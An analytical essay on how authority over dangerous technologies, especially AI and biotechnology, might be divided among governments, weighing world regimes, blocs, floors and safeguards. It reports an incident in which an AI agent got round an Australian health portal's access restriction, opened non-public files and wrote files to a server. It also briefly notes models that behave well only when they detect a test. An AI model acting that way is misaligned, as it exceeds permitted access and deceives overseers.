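|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear weapons | Near-perfect policing in every state |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| Very many people gain by doing slight damage | A much worse version of global warming | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
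| A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

If one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions, every state would have to prevent it. A state that refused to watch its citizens closely, perhaps out of an admirable respect for privacy, would endanger the rest of the world, like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Policing citizens does not help when states themselves have reason to attack, so a general defence needs both strong policing within states and an authority that can make states cooperate. In theory, that authority could be one superpower strong enough to impose its rules in an emergency.

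Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for the danger to appear before acting. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, yet humanity spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arsenals and disarmed only partially. A new weapon might leave governments only days or hours to respond.

He also concedes the main argument for many jurisdictions, which is that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology came to dominate it, it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way. He does not judge whether the protection would be worth that risk. The paper offers one strong reason for world government, though critics sometimes treat it as a plan for one. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

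### How the most optimistic government decides for everyone

Unlike some of these dangers, the unilateralist's curse requires neither malice nor selfishness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty advanced countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, lowering the temperature for all of them.

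Suppose five governments are considering such a project, and its true cost to the world would be $10 billion. Four of them estimate losses of $22 billion, $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion, and the fifth expects a gain of $2 billion. The average estimate is correct, but the fifth government goes ahead alone because it overestimated the project's value by $12 billion. The first government underestimated the value by the same amount, but its error doesn't change the outcome.

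In the general model, each of *n* governments estimates the project's true value *V* with a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If *V* is negative, each government declines with probability *F*(−*V*), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ. The table is calculated for independent errors that follow a bell curve, and gives the project's harm in standard deviations of those errors.

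| True harm | One government | Five governments | Twenty governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

The unilateralist's curse is strongest for mildly harmful projects, because a very harmful one is hard to mistake for a good one. But when a technology has no precedent, the typical error in estimating a project's value may be as large as the harm it would do, so even a very harmful project could be mistaken for a good one.

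When more people or governments assess a project, their average estimate of its value becomes more accurate, which is why a vote among ten governments does so well. But the highest estimate also rises further above the true value, and when anyone can act alone, that estimate determines whether the project goes ahead. National laws do not solve the problem, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

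Governments could weaken the curse without a world authority by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad projects are equally common, each of four actors should proceed only if it estimates a project's value at more than about one standard deviation. For a project whose true harm is one standard deviation, that rule cuts the chance that any of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%. A project with a true benefit of the same size would still go ahead 94% of the time.

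Scientists have held back from risky research before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after scientists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines. But they belonged to a fairly small profession with shared norms, and rival governments may not trust each other enough to do the same.

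A global regime can suffer from the same curse in reverse, because if every member must consent, the most pessimistic one can block action. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can block a resolution that the other four support. A world body that needed unanimity to lift a ban could keep a mistaken ban for a very long time.

It is also unclear whether unilateral action has done more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on the admission. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. People may remember successful mavericks better than those who did harm, such as Thomas Austin, who released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 and gave the country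 a major pest. But few mavericks of the past could have killed millions of people by being wrong, so their record is a poor guide to what mavericks might do with engineered viruses.

### Competition on safety standards

Governments may also take risks they know to be unwise because they fear falling behind. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations soon showed that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1% chance of destroying all life and another ten years of study could have settled the question. The leaders of the American bomb project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

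Suppose two countries are each close to finishing an advanced AI system. Full testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%, but a country that tests while its rival does not will lose the race. Each country values winning at 100, losing at 20 and a disaster at −200. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance of winning.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Country tests** | 57.4 | −2 |
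| **Country skips tests** | 70 | 34 |

Whatever the rival does, each country gains by skipping the tests, so both skip them and each ends up with 34 instead of the 57.4 it would get if both tested. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a more general model and finds that adding teams to a race can increase the danger, as can giving teams better information about each other's progress.

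Real rivalries have had similar effects. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. They also call the American nuclear programme reckless.

Two rivals could escape this trap without a world government. If the winner shared its gains, so that winning was worth 65 and losing 55, a country that skipped tests while its rival ran them would expect only 38.5, and would do better to test too. It would still skip the tests if it expected its rival to skip them, so each country would need a way to verify that the other was testing.

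Competition can also raise standards. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have had to meet California's strict emission rules to sell cars there, and many other states later adopted them. Since 1992, the US aviation regulator has assessed how well other governments supervise their airlines, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new routes to the United States. In both cases, a large market rewarded cleaner or safer products, and the people who set the rules wanted the cleaner air or safer flights for themselves.

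AI companies have a similar reason to make models that obey their users, because banks will not pay for a model that loses their money. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits strangers. Competition may therefore improve the reliability of AI products without doing much to stop a model from helping someone design a virus.

### Whether more AGI projects mean more chances of disaster

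Some opponents of having several AGI projects argue that more projects mean more risk even without a race. They treat each AGI system as a random draw that may turn out aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended, or misaligned. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, the risk is 5% with one project and 23% with five. They also think attacking is easier than defending, so an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would not provide much protection. They would therefore prefer to build AGI systems rarely, inspect each one carefully and use the aligned ones to make the next one safer.

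This is a good argument for caution, but the number of projects is a poor measure of the number of draws. One project that trains five generations of models also draws five times, though it may learn something between draws. The draws of separate companies also aren't independent. If the companies all use the same training methods and so share the same flaws, the total risk with five projects may be much closer to 5% than to 23%, and merging them would do little to reduce it.

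One responsible project could also make the others safer. It might discover a reliable way to align AI systems, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes them seek power. A company might keep a valuable method to itself, but it would have less commercial reason to hide evidence of a danger its rivals also faced.

On the original figures, five projects would be no more dangerous than one if the aligned systems could stop about four in five of the misaligned ones. Nobody knows whether they could, but they probably have a better chance while AI systems are about as capable as human experts than once a system can invent weapons that nothing can defend against.

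### Harm across borders and the Australian portal incident

A country can also suffer from another's lax rules without taking part in any race. On 18 June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation when an Australian health-statistics portal denied it some of the information. The agent got round the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files of its own to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox.

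Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Australia had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, tested its agent, and could threaten legal consequences only afterwards. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to report it. A duty to warn foreign governments promptly would have shortened only the 30-day delay. Better security on the portal might have stopped the agent regardless of what OpenAI did. So although the harm clearly crossed a border, the incident is weak evidence that only a global regime could have prevented it.

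People can also seek out countries with lax rules. American institutions must vet staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that nobody coordinates such checks worldwide, so someone with bad intentions could look for a laboratory in a country where vetting is weaker.

### A world system of governance and extinction risk

Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would make human extinction less likely. They define such a system as a set of global institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles their disputes with an authority they accept, and helps them cooperate. It might be a world state or a voluntary union of sovereign states.

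They expect such a system to help mainly by preventing war between great powers, since only great powers are likely to use enough weapons to threaten the whole species. It would also reduce the rivalry that leads these powers to build such weapons carelessly, and make cooperation easier in a crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment and withheld important data, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines.

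The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at about one in six. If the risk per century stayed the same for a thousand years, the total risk would be about 84%, so a permanent reduction could matter a great deal to anyone who cares about the distant future.

However, the conclusion is partly true by definition, because institutions that failed to reduce the risk of war would not count as a world system of governance. Whether the institutions people actually created would succeed is a separate and harder question. The argument also covers only extinction, and by that measure a world tyranny that kept its subjects alive for a million years would do very well.

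Jebari and Adler discuss a proposal that defenders of many jurisdictions might accept. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has proposed an institution under which nobody could use nuclear weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. It would restrain even the strongest states without merging them into one.

### Violators that a global regime misses

A global regime does not end defection. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons from 1975, but secretly expanded its programme anyway. When an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until the 1990s. The convention had no inspectors, but inspectors can also miss violations. Those who visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites during the 1980s missed a secret uranium enrichment programme that came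 to light after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Montreal Protocol has a more encouraging record. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the treaty bans, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could detect this violation from air samples taken in other countries, but they could not find a small biological laboratory that way.

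Imperfect enforcement can be very useful. If ten states each fail 10% of the time, a regime that stopped nine in ten of the failures would cut the chance of a weakest-link disaster from 65% to about 10%. Enforcement is much less effective when individuals can cause the disaster. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder and could not be deterred. Among 8 billion people that is at least 8,000, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would miss at least eight.

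To do better, governments might have to watch everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which people wear cameras and microphones around their necks, and AI alerts an officer whenever somebody does something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. But even if the AI flagged only one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would flag 8 million innocent people along with the 8,000 dangerous ones.

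The danger may also come from the people who run the system. Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, objects that states have killed far more people than individuals have, and that government scientists can cause a pandemic too. He relies heavily on the unproven claim that research funded by the US government led to Covid-19. The Soviet anthrax leak is better evidence for his argument, because it came from a military facility and watching ordinary citizens would not have prevented it.

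Anyone who seized power would also have such a system ready to use. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before it could operate. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it took the place of a worse one that frightened people would otherwise build in a crisis. But those safeguards would be part of the regime and could fail with it.

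### Defences that contain the harm

A country that can protect itself has less to fear from defectors. If each person infected with a virus would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once vaccines, masks and clean indoor air prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. A country with such defences could limit the damage from another's careless laboratory, so a weakest-link risk would become closer to a contained one. New Zealand eliminated Covid-19 in mid-2020 and used border controls to keep the virus largely out until most adults had been vaccinated, but the controls separated families and stopped nearly all tourism.

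Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the weapon. Having many jurisdictions helps because only one of them has to find the defence.

A defence can take a long time to reach people after it is invented. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, when the recorded death toll had passed 1.5 million. Poor countries waited much longer. Some weapons may also remain easier to use than to stop. Nobody has found a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack in more than 80 years, so countries have to rely on deterrence and agreements.

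### Four tests for a weakest-link risk

The most important test is whether a failure in one jurisdiction would harm people in another whose government had done everything right. If it would not, the risk is contained, however terrible it may be for the people affected.

Whether the rest of the world can recover from a defection depends on how fast the harm spreads and whether it can be reversed. CFCs affect the whole world, but they damage the ozone layer slowly and the layer can heal, so several years of illegal production delayed its recovery without cancelling out everyone else's efforts. The world could not recover in the same way from a hazard that spreads before anyone can respond and that nobody can undo.

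It also matters how small an actor could cause the harm. If only a great power could do it, an agreement among a few governments might be enough. If a student could do it, every state would have to police its own population, and the pressure for mass surveillance would be much greater.

| Hazard | Reach | Reversible? | Speed | Smallest actor | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Global | No | Weeks | A laboratory, perhaps later a small team | Weakest-link |
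| Misaligned superintelligence | Global if it escapes control | Probably not | Unknown, possibly days | A leading AI company | Weakest-link unless others can stop it |
| AI-driven unemployment | Mainly national, with effects through trade | Largely | Years | Many employers together | Mostly contained |
| Biased automated decisions | People subject to the system | Often | Days for a victim, months or years across a country | One office or company | Contained |

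Engineered pandemics are the clearest case for common rules, because a single laboratory can start one that harms every country, however careful its government. Better defences could eventually change where this risk belongs in the table, but few countries have them now.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. People disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developer's control, and whether other AI systems could stop it if it did. If it could escape and nothing could stop it, one reckless project would be enough to harm everyone. Training the most advanced models takes so many chips that an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies able to do it. As training became cheaper, the agreement would cover a smaller share of them.

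AI-driven unemployment crosses borders. An American company that replaces its call centres with AI may put people out of work in the Philippines, where outsourced office services employ more than a million people. A country that taxes automation heavily may lose businesses to one that does not. But one government's bad policy cannot ruin every other labour market, and each government can still retrain workers, pay benefits or tax the companies that profit from automation. Nobody knows which of these responses would work best, so it is useful for countries to try different ones.

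A government's biased decisions can be devastating even though the harm stays within one country. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parents in Belgium were unaffected. Even if other countries had bought the same software, each government could have switched it off without asking the others.

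## Which arrangement guards against which risk

No way of dividing authority among governments protects people equally well from a laboratory leak, a dictator and a badly written benefits rule. Five arrangements cover most of what people have proposed:

- A single world regime has broad, permanent power over dangerous technology and enough force to make every government obey.
- A few large blocs, perhaps five, make their own rules, and each can build and defend its own advanced AI.
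- Many small jurisdictions, a hundred or more, decide separately, and none is much stronger than the rest.
- A global floor is a short list of worldwide prohibitions or duties, with everything else left to each jurisdiction.
- An expiring global regime has the same powers as the single regime, but they end on a fixed date unless the members renew them.

Today's world is somewhere between the blocs and the many jurisdictions, with a few thin floors such as the ban on biological weapons.

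The table grades how well each arrangement protects people from seven risks. Each arrangement is graded as if it already existed, worked roughly as its designers intended, and had officials about as able and honest as today's. The grades exclude the dangers of establishing the arrangement, which for a single regime might include a war. A dagger marks a grade that rests on argument alone, because nobody has tried anything similar enough to supply evidence. The other grades have some support from history, usually from cases on a smaller scale.

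| Risk | Single world regime | A few large blocs | Many small jurisdictions | Global floor | Expiring global regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken rule | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair† |
| Capture | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor† |
| Permanent tyranny | Poor† | Good† | Fair† | Fair† | Poor† |
| Weakest-link technology | Good† | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair† |
| Competition on safety | Good† | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair† |
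| War | Fair† | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair† |
| Contained policy error | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Fair† |

### Reasons for the grades

Under a single regime, a mistaken rule applies to everyone, and there is no other rule to compare it with. The Basel accord had a similar effect on banks. Having many jurisdictions gives the best protection against mistaken rules, but much of that protection is lost when they copy each other, as they did during the pandemic. Five blocs allow some comparison. A global floor, a short list of minimum rules, exposes the whole world only to mistakes in that list. An expiry date cannot prevent a mistake, but it makes governments review the rule.

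A world regime would also be the most valuable institution anyone could capture. Governments already misuse Interpol, which cannot even arrest people. Capturing one of five blocs would still give a group power over a large part of humanity, whereas a small jurisdiction may be easy to capture but would give it little power. Capturing the body that runs a floor would also give a group less power, unless the floor's list covers something as important as AI chips. An expiry date offers little protection against capture, because a group that controlled the regime would probably control the vote on renewal too.

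The grades for permanent tyranny rest only on argument, since nobody has ever ruled the world. Whoever took over a single regime would command every army. Five strong blocs are unlikely to all fall to tyrants unless they depend on the same AI. A hundred small states would offer exiles more places to go, but they might all be too weak to resist a country that pulled ahead in AI. A floor leaves the existing states in place, so it offers whatever protection they offer now. An expiring regime is as dangerous as a permanent one, because a ruler with the only army can ignore the expiry date.

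Many jurisdictions do worst against weakest-link technology, which can harm everyone if one jurisdiction fails to control it. Each jurisdiction is another place where a virus could escape or a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous AI model. Five blocs leave fewer gaps, and their governments can bargain more easily, as the superpowers did over missiles. A single regime should do best, but only if it can police everywhere, which no institution has done. Floors, the minimum rules that all jurisdictions share, have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol has worked well, but the ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme. A regime that expires unless it is renewed protects people until a renewal fails.

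Countries skip safety tests partly because they fear their rivals, so a single regime should remove most of the motive. Rival blocs keep the full motive, as the two superpowers did when they built their nuclear arsenals, and adding competitors can make a race worse. A floor of shared minimum standards helps if it includes the tests that competitors would otherwise skip, much as international minimum standards help in aviation. Under an expiring regime, countries would start preparing to race as the expiry date approached.

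Both divided arrangements guard poorly against war. Two blocs came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Europe's many small states fought each other for centuries. A floor does not restrain these rivalries unless its list covers the weapons. A world regime should make war between states rarer, but it could still suffer civil wars, and members of an expiring one might rearm before each renewal.

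Having many jurisdictions guards best against ordinary policy mistakes, such as a bad school reform, because governments can compare results and repeal what fails. Adding a set of shared minimum rules preserves this advantage if the list stays short. A world of five blocs can run fewer experiments. A single global regime could hold trials in its provinces, but China's experience suggests that officials would choose unrepresentative places and misread the results. Making the regime's rules expire unless renewed would at least prompt a review.

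Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because the risks differ so much in probability and severity. Someone who expects students to be able to build pandemic viruses within a few years should care mostly about the row that covers that risk.

### Ostrom on government with many centres

Most serious proposals mix common rules with local ones, and the theory behind them draws heavily on research into American police. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods. They never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in the same area at direct services to citizens. This challenged a view many scholars held in the 1950s, that the numerous small governments in a typical metropolitan area were chaotic and ought to merge.

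Effective metropolitan government turned out to need units of several sizes, and the larger ones could deal with local tyrants, free riders and expensive research. In a polycentric system, units of all sizes take account of each other by competing, making contracts or bringing their disputes to a shared court.

Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, applied this idea to the climate. Governments had failed to agree on an enforceable treaty, and the usual theory predicted that nobody would cut emissions without one. Yet the mayors of 1,026 American cities had pledged cuts, and ten eastern states were auctioning permits to emit carbon dioxide. Many such measures saved money or improved health locally, which gave people a reason to act early. Ostrom had no doubt that the world needed a treaty, but she thought that doing nothing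 until one arrived was the riskiest course.

She acknowledged the weaknesses. Factories can move to places with looser rules, and some governments do nothing while others pay. Some chemical companies could earn almost twice as much from carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, as from selling the refrigerants whose manufacture produced it, and a few seem to have made the gas mainly for the credits. A study of 93 projects found that most of the consultants who certified the emission cuts lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each case. AI audits could easily be just as poor if many governments demanded them at once and few people knew how to do them.

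Climate change is an easier case for polycentric governance than some AI risks, because emissions add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide that Denmark avoids helps even if another country does nothing, whereas one country's precautions against a weakest-link risk can fail if another country takes none. Ostrom's argument is therefore a much stronger case for early local action on AI fraud or biased software than for leaving weakest-link risks to local action.

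The kinds of government that take part also matter. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a federal and polycentric system for AI, but they say its checks and balances depend on institutions capable of distributing power. They leave authoritarian states to a separate inquiry. Since China is one of the two leading AI powers, a worldwide version of their system would first need the results of that inquiry.

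### Whether to centralise AI governance

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the best-known comparison of central and scattered institutions for AI, treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most international trade, while environmental governance is divided among hundreds of separate treaties.

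A central body has more influence over states than many separate ones, and costs less to take part in. A poor country or a small charity may be able to send someone to one organisation's meetings but not to fifty, and fifty organisations would each have to hire scarce AI experts. But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. Because AI changes so quickly, a treaty that took that long could be obsolete before it came into force.

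A central body may also be easier to capture, because lobbyists have to influence only one institution. But Cihon and colleagues add that scattered institutions favor powerful governments and companies, which can send people to every meeting when small ones cannot. This qualifies the table's grades for capture, because dividing authority among several bodies helps less if the same few interests dominate all of them.

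Governments also have to choose between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators made most of the Paris climate agreement non-binding so that the United States could join without the Senate's consent, but the United States later left. A floor that included every country might be similarly weak, while a strict one might leave out the countries that mattered most.

If one forum fails, its members can sometimes move to another, a tactic Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this when official talks stalled, and they had a treaty by 1997. But the tactic usually favours the powerful. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries.

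Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body for a coherent set of AI issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advise governments to track whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise. They do not say how poorly those bodies would have to perform to justify a central one, and waiting is riskier the faster AI improves.

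### Bednar on overlapping safeguards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a federation as a combination of shared rule and self-rule, so a global floor would be a very loose federation. Member governments are always tempted to exploit a federation for their own gain. In *The Robust Federation* (2008), Jenna Bednar argues that no single safeguard against this is sufficient, but that different safeguards can make up for each other's weaknesses.

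In Bednar's model, each safeguard relies on an imperfect signal of whether a government has broken the rules and imposes a penalty when the signal passes a threshold. A high threshold lets governments cheat, and a low one penalises so many innocent governments that independence starts to look better than membership.

Using different kinds of safeguard can avoid some of this conflict. Inspectors who can only publish a report can reasonably act on weak evidence, because a mistaken report does limited harm, but a body that can cut off a country's supply of chips should wait for strong evidence. Governments can also retaliate against each other directly, though a University of Michigan summary of Bednar's work describes this as inefficient.

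*The Robust Federation* (2008) explains that rules need an enforcer who is both able and willing to defend them. In a federation such as Canada, voters and courts can often play that role. The book's theory applies only partly to the whole world, because there is no global electorate and international courts depend on states to carry out their judgements.

### The one risk that a world government worsens

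In his essay *Singleton*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a world government would reduce most existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear war would become less likely, a single strategy against pandemics would replace uncoordinated national ones, and workable rules for AI and synthetic biology would at least be conceivable. The exception is the risk of a stable world tyranny that relies on mass surveillance. Anyone deciding whether to support a world government therefore has to compare the risks it would reduce with the chance that it would become despotic.

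By Armstrong's modest standard, a world government is acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. He suspects, from what he admits is an informal look at history, that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after a regime's first few generations of leaders. But most of that history took place in a world with foreign rivals, and Armstrong wonders whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had not left en masse. The best evidence would come from large modern democracies cut off from the rest of the world, but he knows of no good examples.

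One commenter worried, much as Waltz did, that wars between states would become civil wars under a single regime. This worry is the main reason the single regime gets only a "Fair" for war.

Armstrong also points out that showing a transparent world government would be better than a secretive one does not settle whether to have either. A safeguard such as complete transparency changes the answer only if a world government would be worth having with it but not without it.

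### Six safeguards and how each could fail

A narrow remit limits the reach of a body's mistakes and the power anyone gains by capturing it. If the members of the Montreal Protocol had run it badly, for example, the world's schools would not have suffered. But a narrow remit encourages people to ignore side effects. From 1987 the Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took almost three decades to agree to phase them down.

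A body can also have influence beyond its remit. Cihon and colleagues recount that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO. An AI body that controlled only large training runs would gain power over medicine, journalism and weapons if everyone in those fields came to depend on the models those runs produce.

Separating inspection from enforcement protects countries from a captured inspectorate. If one organisation both finds violations and punishes them, whoever controls it can punish any enemy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council. The drawback is that violations may go unpunished. In 2016 international investigators found that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed Security Council sanctions.

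Several independent verifiers can catch each other's mistakes, and if one is captured, the others can still report what they find. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that the country was rebuilding its nuclear programme. International inspectors found no evidence of this and were right. The United States invaded anyway, so independent findings do little good if the strongest country ignores them. Verifiers can also fail together if they use the same methods, or if the people they inspect choose and pay them. Banks, for example, chose and paid the rating agencies that overrated subprime mortgage securities.

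A right to withdraw protects a country from almost any failure of the body it joined, including a takeover. It also gives the body's officials a reason to treat members well. But the country most likely to leave is often the one that wants to do what the treaty forbids, so the right brings back the risk of defection. A member can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it says extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

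Longer notice and continued inspections would make such an exit harder to exploit, but they would also delay a country with a good reason to leave. When a risk is contained, a country that leaves mainly endangers itself, so the right to leave can carry few conditions. A powerful regime can also make that right worthless. The Soviet constitution gave every republic the right to secede, yet for decades people who called for secession risked prison.

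An expiry date protects against lock-in because a rule's supporters must persuade governments to renew it, whereas under a permanent regime its critics must persuade them to repeal it. If a harmful treaty comes up for renewal every five years and has an even chance of being renewed each time, it lasts ten years on average. A treaty with no expiry date and a 3% chance of repeal each year lasts about 33 years on average. But good treaties can expire too, and one with a 90% chance of renewal every five years has only a 39% chance of lasting fifty years.

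New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ran out in February 2026. Members can remove an expiry date, as they did in 1995 when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent after its first 25 years. If renewal needs everyone's consent, one government can end an arrangement that the others want to keep. In November 2017, Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of the mandate for the investigators in Syria, who had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack the month before.

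Romano's procedure for approved departures from Basel, set out in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, addresses mistaken rules and common-cause failure. It would let a country depart from one rule without leaving the whole regime. The country would submit its alternative to other members for review. If they approved it, they would monitor its effects and disallow it if it increased systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the whole financial system. Her example pairs the simple limit on borrowing with a requirement that banks issue some debt whose holders are among the last to be repaid.

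It depends on reviewers being able to tell whether a departure is dangerous. Romano herself cites a survey that found 31 measures of systemic risk, based on ten definitions, and she argues that no measure stays reliable as markets change. Reviewers who wanted to protect their own banks could probably find a measure that justified refusing a departure. A dangerous departure might also look harmless until the next crisis.

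*The non-reversal of delegation in international standard-setting in finance* (Quaglia) describes the Basel standards as non-binding soft law, so powerful countries may not ask for permission at all. *The U.S. and the Basel Endgame* (Kutler, 2025) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was loath to "outsource decision-making to international bodies".

Governments can also depart from the standards by delaying them. According to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026), the European Union had adopted almost all of Basel III, the set of rules that followed the financial crisis, except those on banks' trading. Fernando Restoy of the Bank for International Settlements called delays unwelcome in GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*, though he said the Committee had not yet seen fundamental departures. Romano's procedure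 would at least add monitoring to departures governments may make anyway.

### A treaty on large AI training runs

Imagine that forty countries, including the United States and China, agree to require permission for training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. That limit is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

In one version of the treaty, a permanent agency inspects data centres, tests models, grants licences and can order members to stop selling chips to a violator. Changing the rules requires the consent of nine-tenths of the members, and no member may leave. At first this works well, because companies cannot avoid the tests by moving and neither superpower has much reason to fear that the other is secretly ahead.

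In the third year, researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. The threshold is now ten times too high, but five members whose companies profit from the new method, enough to block a change, refuse to lower it. In the sixth year, the agency learns that its safety test, which every licensed model passed, misses models that behave well only when they detect a test. In the ninth year, two governments gain control of the agency's board. They approve their own companies' training runs and reject everyone else's, and the other members can neither leave nor legally build a comparable model.

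Now suppose the treaty must be renewed every five years and any member can leave with a year's notice, during which inspections continue. Three inspectorates check every large data centre and test every model. The United States and its allies run one, China and its partners run another, and a group of neutral states runs the third. Each uses its own equipment and methods, and the member governments impose any penalties themselves.

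The cheaper training method still causes problems, but governments can insist on a new threshold when the treaty comes up for renewal two years later. Three different safety tests are more likely than one to catch a deceptive model. If two governments took over an inspectorate, they would control only one of the three inspectorates, and the other members could leave.

However, rival inspectorates may protect their friends. Suppose three inspectorates each have, independently, an 80% chance of noticing a secret training run and a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a given country. If penalties require two accusations, the three together catch 90% of secret runs and have a 0.7% chance each year of wrongly condemning a given innocent country, compared with 80% and 5% for a single agency with the same abilities. But if China's inspectorate will never accuse China, the other two must both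 notice a secret Chinese run, and the chance of catching it falls to 64%, below the 80% chance with a single honest agency.

If one accusation were enough for penalties, the two willing inspectorates would catch 96% of secret Chinese runs, but they would wrongly condemn China almost 10% of the time. A compromise would let any single inspectorate demand a joint visit but require two accusations for penalties. This fits Bednar's theory, because the milder response needs less evidence.

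The end date creates a more serious problem. As it approached, companies could stockpile chips to start an enormous training run the day after the treaty lapsed. Each government would see the others' companies doing this and might decide to let the treaty lapse. Members could reduce this danger by making only the limit temporary and keeping the duty to admit inspectors permanent. A country would then know if a rival had started a large run.

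Which version is safer depends largely on how dangerous a year without limits would be. Suppose the permanent agency has a 1% chance of capture each year, and one capture in ten leads to a lasting tyranny. Over twenty years, the risk of such a tyranny is about 1.8%. The temporary treaty comes up for renewal three times during that period. If each renewal has a 20% chance of failing and governments then need two years to agree on a replacement, the world spends an average of 1.2 years without limits. The two versions are equally risky if each of those years carries a 1.5% chance of catastrophe.

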